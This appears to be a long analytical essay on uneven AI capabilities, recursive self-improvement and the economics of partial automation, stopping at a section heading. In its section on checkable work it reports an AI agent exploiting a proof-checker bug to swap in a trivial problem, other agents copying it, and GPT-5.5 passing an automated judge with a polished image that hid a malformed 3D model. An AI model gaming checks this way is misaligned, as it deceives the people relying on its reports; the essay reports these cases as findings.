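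Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* posed rank 30 as a challenge in the hope that an AI could meet it only with a useful new idea. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported in November that this had not happened. The searchers had gone through roughly 10^19 curves with AI's help, but they used the method Elkies devised in 2006. One of them, Samuel Li, found several new surfaces to use it on. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and the mathematicians who spoke to Quanta saw no sign of the idea needed to find out.

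The search shows AI's current limits, as Quanta's headline says, but people have reached the same limit, so it doesn't show that AI lacks something mathematicians have. A computer could check a proof that ranks have no upper limit as easily as the Navier–Stokes proof. Finding one is hard because someone looking for the missing idea may get no encouragement until the very end, whereas a searcher who finds rank 31 knows that the search is making progress.

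### How uneven AI still is

AI researchers have long known that machines can excel at things people find hard and fail at things people find easy. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure this. For each task, they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

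z = (x − μ)/σ

The unevenness index J is the standard deviation of the model's z values, each capped at 3 in either direction so that one extreme result cannot dominate. A model that is equally good or bad at everything, relative to people, has a J of 0.

The paper's example uses two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15 in a mathematics contest where people averaged 6.24, which gives a z of 1.99. It scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, where people averaged 64.2%, which gives a z of −1.02. Together, these results give it a J of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved more on ARC-AGI-1 than on mathematics, and J fell to 0.91. A model with a perfect score in mathematics and the 98.5% that the best models now get on ARC-AGI-1 would have a J of about 0.5.

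AI has become much more even on these two tests. But both are well-defined puzzles, and the result depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports that GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic work tasks, while AI's economic effects remained muted. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, attribute part of this difference to the fact that such tasks come with clear instructions and most of the necessary material, whereas a large part of many jobs is working out what to do and finding the material.

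Models do much worse when they have to deliver finished work to a client. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers were paid to complete, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the professional's. The best system passed on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in late 2025. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The testers allowed up to 24 hours per project and added a second AI agent to criticise the first one's work. Even so, Fable 5 produced a ring design with prongs modelled so crudely that a client would have rejected it.

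On this index, projects that take people longer are no harder for AI, whereas longer tasks are harder for it among the software tasks METR uses to measure time horizons. Models can finish in minutes some digital art and programming projects that would take a person hours. They can't yet transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, which skilled people do quickly. This may give LeCun's view some support, because those two tasks depend on hearing or sight in real time.

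Long, messy projects are also difficult for AI models. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test in which models do projects that would take several weeks, using thousands of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data files. Fable 5 did best, but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. A few modest improvements could still make such a system useful, because a small gain on each requirement can greatly raise the chance of meeting them all. If a task has 20 independent requirements and a model meets each with 84% probability, it meets all of them 3% of the time. At 95% it would succeed on 36% of tasks, and at 99% on 82%.

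The newest models have not closed these gaps. In October, Fable 5.1 and Astra met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its own staff. Hong and colleagues say that all of the work would have needed revision or been unacceptable. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short in November. The business scholar Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

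### Why checkable work came first

AI is strongest in programming and mathematics because reinforcement learning works well only if the developer can tell good attempts from bad ones, and in these fields a computer can do this at almost no cost. Work on the Navier–Stokes problem shows the scale that automatic checking allows. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, which adds up to a century of continuous work. Most of them could fail without doing any harm, because a proof checker could reject their mistakes.

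An unreliable judge does the most damage at the edge of a model's ability, where good attempts are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 attempts are good, and the judge accepts all of those along with 5% of the bad ones. It then rewards 100 good attempts and 495 bad ones, so 83% of the rewards go to bad work, and the model learns to produce bad work that the judge accepts.

The Remote Labor Index provides a real example. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens each project's files and decides whether a client would accept them. The judge had worked well on earlier models, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. At least 65% of the projects it accepted were therefore ones that people had rejected. One project required a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 produced a malformed 3D model and made an attractive picture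 with an image generator. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around the model, and AI is still poor at using 3D software.

Morris and colleagues suggest that training on automatically checkable answers may make models more uneven, although they do not measure this. Automatic checks can also be exploited. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which one AI agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents soon copied it. Some tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

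### Gaps that close one by one, or a lasting divide

Optimists can point out that AI keeps gaining abilities it was said to lack. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in about five months. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and the staff now partly automate that step. AI is also getting better at remote work, although human evaluators have to judge every project. The problem of unreliable judges may shrink as AI gets better at using software, since a model that can operate design software can both build a 3D bathroom and inspect it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored about seven points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75.

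Sceptics reply that the gaps closing fastest are those where developers can generate unlimited practice problems and grade the answers reliably, and that much valuable work will never allow this. A company learns only years later, if at all, whether its strategy was good, and it cannot rerun the decision 10,000 times. METR's staff likewise had to judge for themselves whether AI evaluations designed by models were useful. If skill on checkable problems carries over poorly to other work, as Sutskever argues, models could prove theorems that no person can prove and still need supervision to do ordinary office work.

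The division between checkable and uncheckable work is too neat, though. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on office procedures such as personnel administration and customer service, and a program checked the results by inspecting the final state of the databases. The best model scored only 51%, perhaps because developers had not yet trained models much on such work or because it requires keeping track of many connected systems. Models have also improved quickly at some work that computers can't check.

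The evidence fits slower progress in some areas better than a permanent barrier. AI improves fastest where feedback is easy to get, accurate and frequent, and more slowly where getting feedback means running a robot, working with a client or waiting several years. Some skill carries over between the two kinds of area, but nobody has measured how much. If progress in the slower areas were slow enough, AI would still fall short of general intelligence for a long time.

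The Remote Labor Index could help decide between the two readings. The best system's rate of acceptable results rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than eight months, which is about a sevenfold increase in the odds. Another increase of that size would take the rate to almost 60% by early 2027. If the rate instead stays below 30% for a couple of years while scores in mathematics and programming keep climbing, the sceptics will have much stronger evidence for a lasting divide.

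## Whether AI can push past its limits by doing AI research

AI research is cognitive work, much of it programming, and AI already does a growing share of it. If AI helps researchers find better methods faster, developers may be able to work around a shortage of training text, chips or money by using less of each. But AI's help may only postpone a plateau if improvements get harder to find as research advances.

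Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system's ability to design and develop its own successor without people. Anthropic says that the company has not reached that point and that doing so is not inevitable. But the feedback can matter long before then, because an AI that only assists its developers still helps them build a better assistant.

### When research speeds itself up

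Economists often describe research with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI methods, so that doubling A halves the compute needed for a given level of ability, and let R be research effort. In suitable units, A grows at the rate

g = R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. With λ = 0.6, twice the effort brings about 1.5 times the progress. AI agents doing research may duplicate work too, and Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts more loss and repetition as companies add agents. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become once researchers have found the easy ones.

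If R stays fixed, growth always slows. But suppose AI does the research and R rises in proportion to A, because more efficient methods let the same chips run more AI researchers. Growth is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is less than β. The table gives the factor by which each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate when λ = 0.6.

| Research effort | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 |
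|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Rises in proportion to A | 1.07 | 0.87 |
| Rises with the square root of A | 0.87 | 0.71 |

A factor of 1.07 means that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 15 times the length of the first. Real systems can't do that, and Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives one reason. Growth can only become infinite by a finite date if the time needed for each cycle of AI improving AI shrinks rapidly towards zero. While each new generation of models takes months to train, progress can accelerate but cannot explode in this mathematical sense.

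With a factor of 0.87, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. After ten doublings, A is about 1,000 times higher and the next doubling takes four times as long as the first. So even with a weakening feedback loop, AI could improve a lot before anyone would say it had plateaued.

### Experiments need compute

The bottom row of the table shows what happens if AI can supply more thinking but not more experiments. Most ideas for improving a model need to be tested, and tests use chips. Epoch AI estimated that about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and most of the rest to experiments. If thinking and experiments contribute equally to research and the supply of chips is fixed, 100 times as many AI researchers produce only ten times the effective effort. With β = 0.5, this limit makes the loop fade instead of accelerate.

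Nobody knows how far thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, companies could readily substitute researchers for compute. When they assumed that useful experiments must grow with the largest AI models, extra researchers were of little use without extra compute. Better methods reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, so the basic model may be right about work that researchers can test on small networks.

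### Ideas that get harder to find

In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and three other economists showed that research had become less productive in many industries. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

In this model, whether AI research accelerates or stalls depends on the ratio λ/β, so the work does not clearly support the sceptics who cite it as evidence of a stall. When growth is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Chip density doubled about 20 times over those four decades while research effort doubled about four times, so λ/β was about 5. Although ideas for better chips got harder to find, progress would have accelerated if chips had been able to do the research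 themselves, with effort rising in proportion to density. For the economy as a whole, Bloom's figures imply a ratio of about a third, so the same feedback loop would have faded quickly.

AI seems to lie between the two. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1. At that ratio, a loop in which effort rose exactly in proportion to efficiency would be on the borderline between accelerating and fading.

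### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues then used the ECI to estimate how much effort actually rises. Multiplying efficiency by e, or about 2.7, adds around 6.5 points to the ECI. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must in turn multiply research effort by e, an increase of about 15% per point.

The best available estimate is that staff productivity rises by about 9% for each point a model gains in capability. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was hard to detect. For a self-sustaining loop, productivity would have had to rise by a factor of e^(16/6.5), or nearly 12, over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from a survey and because engineers'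 time is only one input to research.

At 9% per point, a 1% improvement in efficiency leads, through better AI, to a further 0.56%, which leads to another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of 2.3%. Each gain is about 0.56 times the one before. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calls a similar ratio a reproduction number, a term from epidemiology. When the ratio is below 1, as it is here, the loop amplifies progress that comes from elsewhere but cannot replace it. AI would eventually advance 2.3 times as fast as it would without the loop, but progress would fade if companies stopped adding chips and people. If the ratio were above 1, AI could keep accelerating with no new inputs, and a shortage of chips or money would no longer be enough to cause a plateau.

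The estimate is too rough to say with confidence whether AI is above or below 1. Cunningham and colleagues list several published figures for the yearly gain in efficiency, and the answer depends on which one is used. The calculations below assume that research inputs triple each year and that each ECI point makes research 9% more productive.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain per ECI point needed | Strength of the loop | Eventual pace of progress |
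|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% | 0.47 | 1.9 times as fast |
| 3 times | 15% | 0.56 | 2.3 times as fast |
| 3.5 times | 13% | 0.64 | 2.8 times as fast |
| 10 times | 7% | 1.18 | Keeps accelerating |

The 9% is also an average, and the benefit per point has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine of the 16 points, the loop would already have been at the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests its researchers find these models far more useful than they did a year ago. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists wrote that the evidence that the loop would die out was not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

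### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence that AI has already changed the pace of AI progress is METR's assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

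From October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI rose 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or because the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks.

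METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

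Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, including details of the bottlenecks. METR reports that Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. The scores also come from well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

Still, the finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz adds that a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress could explain the public models alone, but that Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

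A doubling of the pace does not show that the loop can sustain itself, because a loop with a strength of about 0.5 would eventually produce the same doubling and then no further acceleration. But feedback takes several generations of models to have its full effect, so a stronger loop could also produce only a doubling in its first year. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* notes that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible, and that fast progress can occur without it.

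### Can AI do the research alone?

Cunningham and colleagues describe the results on benchmarks of AI research as mixed. Models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they solve few complex debugging problems. Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers at making research decisions. In April 2026 its Mythos Preview model beat the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

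Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that such benchmarks cover only narrow tasks with easily verified results, so they chose more open-ended work. They took the research questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an AI agent, with thousands of dollars to spend and six days to write its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers judged the agents' papers and rejected both.

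The agents appear from their logs to have failed mainly because of poor judgement. They proposed research directions that impressed the experts, then abandoned those directions after quick tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. When automated reviews found many of the faults that the experts later raised, the agents added caveats instead of running better experiments. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for running models unspent.

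Two papers are a small sample. The judges also knew a machine had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Better software around the model might also fix several of the failures, such as stopping early. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their group are known for doubting explosive progress, and say they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them.

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) report much more success in other fields. They gave groups of coding agents a topic and access to the literature, and told them to keep making useful progress. Within weeks the agents had written notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in what they had checked, but estimated that a full review would take months. The agents mostly did incremental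 theory, which is easier to verify than a claim about how a large model will behave after training, though much of AI research is also incremental.

If people remain necessary for choosing directions and judging results, those steps will limit the speed-up. If AI does 80% of a project 100 times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, the project takes 20.8% of the original time, which is about five times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Kirgis and colleagues expect it to matter if many steps that need people remain.

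The easy gains may also run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, because people often observe that agents get only the low-hanging fruit. A program that uses half of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast, no matter how good the agent tuning it is. Such work could produce a burst of progress that looks like the start of an intelligence explosion and then stops.

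### A crowded field

AI could also slow its own progress by drawing researchers towards the same few ideas. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analysed 7.2 million computer science papers published from 1990 to 2025. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the papers' keywords were distributed. It is 0 when every keyword gets equal attention and close to 1 when a few get nearly all. The coefficient was flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 after the transformer appeared in 2017. Of 918,862 moves researchers made between subfields, 54% were into AI.

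Lu and colleagues also counted ideas, treating each noun that became established in the papers' abstracts as one idea. The number of active ideas grew after each breakthrough and later fell below the level where their fitted curve leveled off. The fall was modest after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, and severe after the transformer. They conclude that each breakthrough uses up some of the variety of ideas that researchers would have combined to produce the next. In the research model, this would make β larger as the field grew more successful.

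The narrowing of attention seems real, but its effect on future discoveries is much less certain. Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) objects that nouns are not the same as ideas, since researchers can describe a new method in old words. It also notes that the study leaves out much of the unpublished work done inside companies. This gap is serious because the methods that ended the apparent stall of 2024 came largely from companies. Reasoning models were developed in the same years that attention narrowed, so the narrowing has not yet stopped the field from finding something new.

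### The case against an explosion

Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to be self-sustaining. Naam says that real research is harder than benchmarks and that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources. As ideas get harder to find, companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

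By Cunningham's formula, if the loop is five to ten times too weak, 16 points of progress made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, but people judge their own productivity badly, so the lower range may be closer to the truth.

The best reply to Naam is METR's report, which gave its estimate less than six weeks after he wrote in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. If AI caused the whole doubling and the feedback has had time to work through, the loop needs to become only about twice as strong for runaway acceleration. But METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 times. The loop would then need to be more than four times as strong, which is close to Naam's range. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and he still expects progress to be very fast by the standards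 of almost any other technology. He therefore makes a good argument against an explosion but gives little support to a plateau.

### A burst of pretraining advances in 2027?

Pachocki thinks another rapid series of pretraining advances could come as early as 2027. At the pace METR measured for 2026, OpenAI's log-perplexity would take about five or six months to fall from 0.76 to 0.68–0.70, where he expects further transformative abilities.

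Pachocki's forecast is plausible even if AI does little or nothing to speed up its own development. If the floor for OpenAI's test code is between 0.5 and 0.6, the scaling formula implies that reaching 0.69 would take roughly 8 to 42 times the effective compute. At the twelvefold yearly growth implied by Ord's figures, that would take 10 to 18 months. Seeing the forecast come true would therefore not show that the loop is strong.

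The main reason for doubt is that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly improved for almost three years, even though the company had plenty of money and talent. A large training budget therefore doesn't guarantee steady gains. AI agents may make another such stall less likely by finding bugs and unstable settings sooner. This could be one of their most useful contributions to pretraining, and it wouldn't require original ideas.

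### Faster progress in the same few areas

Even a self-sustaining loop in which AI improves AI might not produce general intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that most of the economy needs, and only the narrow ones have to feed back into research to sustain the loop. AI could improve rapidly at writing efficient code and raising benchmark scores while remaining poor at office work or handling objects, where better algorithms may not make up for a lack of data.

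That would be a strange plateau, with ability rising fast in mathematics and programming but hardly at all elsewhere. It might not last, because a system that is very good at improving algorithms could discover how to make AI learn from little experience or keep learning on the job. Researchers would then have a way to turn narrow progress into broad progress. But such research is much more open-ended than tuning code, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were bad at it in mid-2026.

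## How much economic growth partial automation can bring

If AI stays superb at some kinds of work and poor at others, how much richer it makes people will depend largely on the work it can't do. Estimates for the next few years range from a gain too small to notice to growth of 15% a year, and better forecasts of AI progress would not narrow this range much. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will improve.

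### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he used a result called Hulten's theorem. When a technology makes some tasks a little cheaper, the productivity of the whole economy rises by roughly

gain = share of the economy affected × proportion of the cost saved

If firms spend 5% of their budgets on bookkeeping and AI makes bookkeeping 20% cheaper, productivity rises by 1%.

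Acemoglu estimated that AI could help with tasks that make up about 20% of the economy, and that firms would find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of the economy. In early experiments, AI cut the labour cost of a task by about 27%, which lowers the total cost by 14.4%, since tasks also need equipment and buildings. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade (an early draft put it at 0.71%). Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to 0.53%, because the experiments covered work that is easy to learn, such as drafting a short business document, and he expected AI to help less with harder work.

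Critics mostly accept the method and dispute the numbers. The 23% figure comes from a study of computer vision, which firms often had to adapt to each task at considerable cost, whereas one language model can do many kinds of office work. The experiments used no model newer than the ChatGPT of early 2023. Acemoglu also left out scientific discoveries made with AI's help. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of Acemoglu's inputs and got a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his estimate.

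Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small savings. If AI made half of all tasks free, multiplying those tasks' share by the saving would give a gain of 50%, but a fuller calculation can give 100% or 300%, depending on what the displaced workers do next.

### Why the remaining tasks matter so much

The fuller calculation treats the economy as a chain of tasks that depend on one another. A task that AI does not speed up is a weak link, because it holds back everything that depends on it. Charles Jones, the Stanford economist behind the 1995 model of research, centred an article in the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* on this idea. Conversable Economist, a blog by the journal's managing editor, recounts his main illustration, the space shuttle Challenger. It exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made some rubber seals brittle, and better engines would not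 have saved it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate even when computers do the arithmetic instantly.

How tightly weak links bind depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0.5 and one task's output becomes 10% cheaper relative to another's, people use only about 5% more of it relative to the other. With equally important tasks and σ = 0.5, total output Y is

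Y = 1 / (average of 1/y)

where y is the output of each task. Take an economy of 100 tasks, each with one worker who produces one unit, so that Y is 1. AI then makes 50 of the tasks free, which means their output is unlimited and their 1/y is zero. The average of 1/y falls to 0.5, and total output doubles. If the 50 displaced workers move to the other tasks, each of those has two workers and produces two units. The average falls to 0.25, and output is four times what it was.

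For any automated share w, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − w) if the displaced workers stay idle and 1/(1 − w)² if they move to other work.

| Share of tasks AI makes free | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

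If AI did 90% of all tasks, the economy could become 100 times larger. But people would still do the other 10%, and once the transition was complete, output could grow only as fast as people got better at those tasks or their number increased. At 100%, human work would no longer limit output, because adding machines would be enough to produce more of everything. "No limit" refers only to human work, since land, energy and raw materials would still run short. General intelligence as defined here covers cognitive work, so reaching the bottom row would also require capable robots, which it could presumably help to design.

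Making a task 100 times faster can bring almost as much growth as making it instantaneous. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, describes an economy that produces only articles and buildings. Writing articles 100 times faster might only double the size of that economy, because people can't use articles in place of buildings. If both kinds of work have equal weight, the formula gives growth to 1.98 times the original size, compared with 2 times if writing were instantaneous.

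### How much the elasticity changes the answer

Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to cognitive work, which they put at about a third of GDP. If AI did all of this work for free, GDP would rise by 14% with an elasticity of 0.25, by 50% at 0.5, and by 238% at 0.75. At an elasticity of 1 or more, a single free task would make output infinite, which is a good reason to think the true value is lower. They prefer 0.3, which gives a gain of 18%.

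Citing Jones's article, Conversable Economist reports a 19% gain if AI replaces half of all economic inputs. The formula gives 19% for half of all inputs only if σ is about 0.2. The figure probably refers to half of labour, which is about a third of GDP, because the formula then gives 18–19% with σ at 0.3.

In these calculations, displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 48% instead of 18% at an elasticity of 0.3, and 100% instead of 50% at 0.5. Few lawyers would be as good at electrical work as current electricians, so the actual gain is probably somewhere in between. How well people can change jobs affects the gain about as much as the difference between the two elasticities does.

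Jones and Tonetti get a gain of just 2% for software alone, since software is about 2% of GDP and they use an elasticity of 0.5 for this example. That seems too low. Their estimate of software's share of GDP is based on the publishing industry, which leaves out programmers who work for banks, hospitals and manufacturers. More importantly, the calculation keeps the list of automated tasks fixed, whereas firms with unlimited free software would use it to automate work that people do now.

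### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that services such as live music kept getting more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did two centuries ago. But musicians could work in factories instead, so their pay has to rise roughly in line with factory pay. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. The Gradient gives modern examples: televisions and food have become cheaper, while health care and education take a growing share of people's income.

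In the model, the better AI gets at a fixed set of tasks, the less each new improvement adds to total output. Suppose AI makes workers 100 times as productive at half of all tasks, and workers can move freely between tasks. Total output roughly triples, but the share of spending that goes to the improved tasks falls from 50% to 9%. At the start, a 10% improvement in productivity at those tasks would have raised total output by about 5%. Afterwards, the same improvement adds only 0.9%.

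Computers have followed this pattern. In a talk published as the San Francisco Fed's *Chad Jones* (2025), Jones said that spending on computers rose from about 2.5% of GDP to 3.1% in the 1990s, then fell to about 2% over the next 25 years. The number of computers grew rapidly, but prices fell faster.

Technology can therefore keep improving while its contribution to growth fades, unless it spreads to new kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but the machines they already used had still improved as much as they did, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Their research suggests that it would harm the economy more if AI stopped spreading to new tasks than if it stopped getting better at the tasks it already does.

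The exact figure is not very reliable. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each decade, a step they call heroic. Their minimum loss also depends on the elasticity, rising from 57% at 0.1 to 134% at 0.5. A loss above 100% implies that productivity would have fallen for 70 years even as machines improved, which is hard to believe.

### Slow explosions

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics, computers and the internet. Jones thinks AI could break this pattern but expects weak links to delay the change. He and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas, which make more automation possible.

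In the model's slow version, machines improve at the historical pace for business as a whole, and growth rises to only 2.5% by 2075. In the fast version, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and comes close to 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. The model is no longer realistic once incomes become infinite, but growth would be extremely fast before then.

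If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually drops to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their work. In the slow version, however, this future looks the same as full automation for the next 75 years, so whether AI ever takes over the last few tasks would hardly affect anyone working today. In the fast version, it would matter by the 2050s.

Jones and Tonetti are still revising their estimates. In their January 2026 draft, incomes in the slow version were 19% above trend by 2060, but they lowered this to 13% in the March draft. In slides from May, Jones raised his estimate of growth in the fast version to 13% by 2040.

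Some readers think even that is too slow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, expecting automation to come sooner than Jones does, and argues that the elasticity matters less once the weak links are no longer human labour. This is right within the model, since machines can multiply faster than people. But it assumes that AI gets past the weak links, which would not happen if progress stopped short of general intelligence.

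### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed short-term model. It calculates how AI would affect the American economy by the start of 2030 under three sets of assumptions, without assigning probabilities to them. The paper comes from the research institute of Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the subject.

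| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for that work | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Resulting share of work done with or by AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with a world without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

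Without AI, growth would be 2%, so the modest case adds less than half a point.

The model begins with Acemoglu's method. In the substantial case, labour earns 60% of income, AI does 12% of the work, and it lowers costs by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying these gives a productivity gain of about 3%. GDP rises by more than productivity because automation makes it profitable to build more data centres and other equipment, so the economy has 13.8% more capital than it otherwise would. In the modest case, the productivity gain is 0.7%, almost the same as Acemoglu's, but over about six years instead of ten.

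In the extreme case, AI does about half of all cognitive work and no physical work, which is well short of general intelligence. Partial automation could therefore produce very fast growth for a while, but AI would have to spread extremely quickly. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of human work and people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. That share would have to grow more than 20-fold in three and a half years to reach the extreme case.

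Growth like that also could not continue if AI stayed confined to cognitive work. In this model, cognitive jobs account for 62.4% of labour, and the elasticity is 0.5. If AI did all the cognitive work for free and every displaced worker took a physical job, GDP would roughly double with the amount of capital held fixed. In that case, if investors added capital until its return was back to normal, GDP would be about seven times as large as it was originally. At the extreme case's 2030 pace, the economy would reach the lower ceiling in a little over three years and the higher one in 12 or 13. Growth after that would depend on robots, better methods in physical work, or more people.

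Korinek and Donghyun Suh examined the longer run in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines take over increasingly complex ones. In one scenario, machines can do everything people can within 20 years, and in a more aggressive one, within five. In both, output grows much faster because machines can replace the last scarce workers. In a third scenario, some tasks always remain too complex for machines, and the economy continues much as before. The Anthropic Institute's model stops at 2030, partly because it leaves out robots, so it can't show which of these scenarios its extreme case would lead to.

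### Weak links in software

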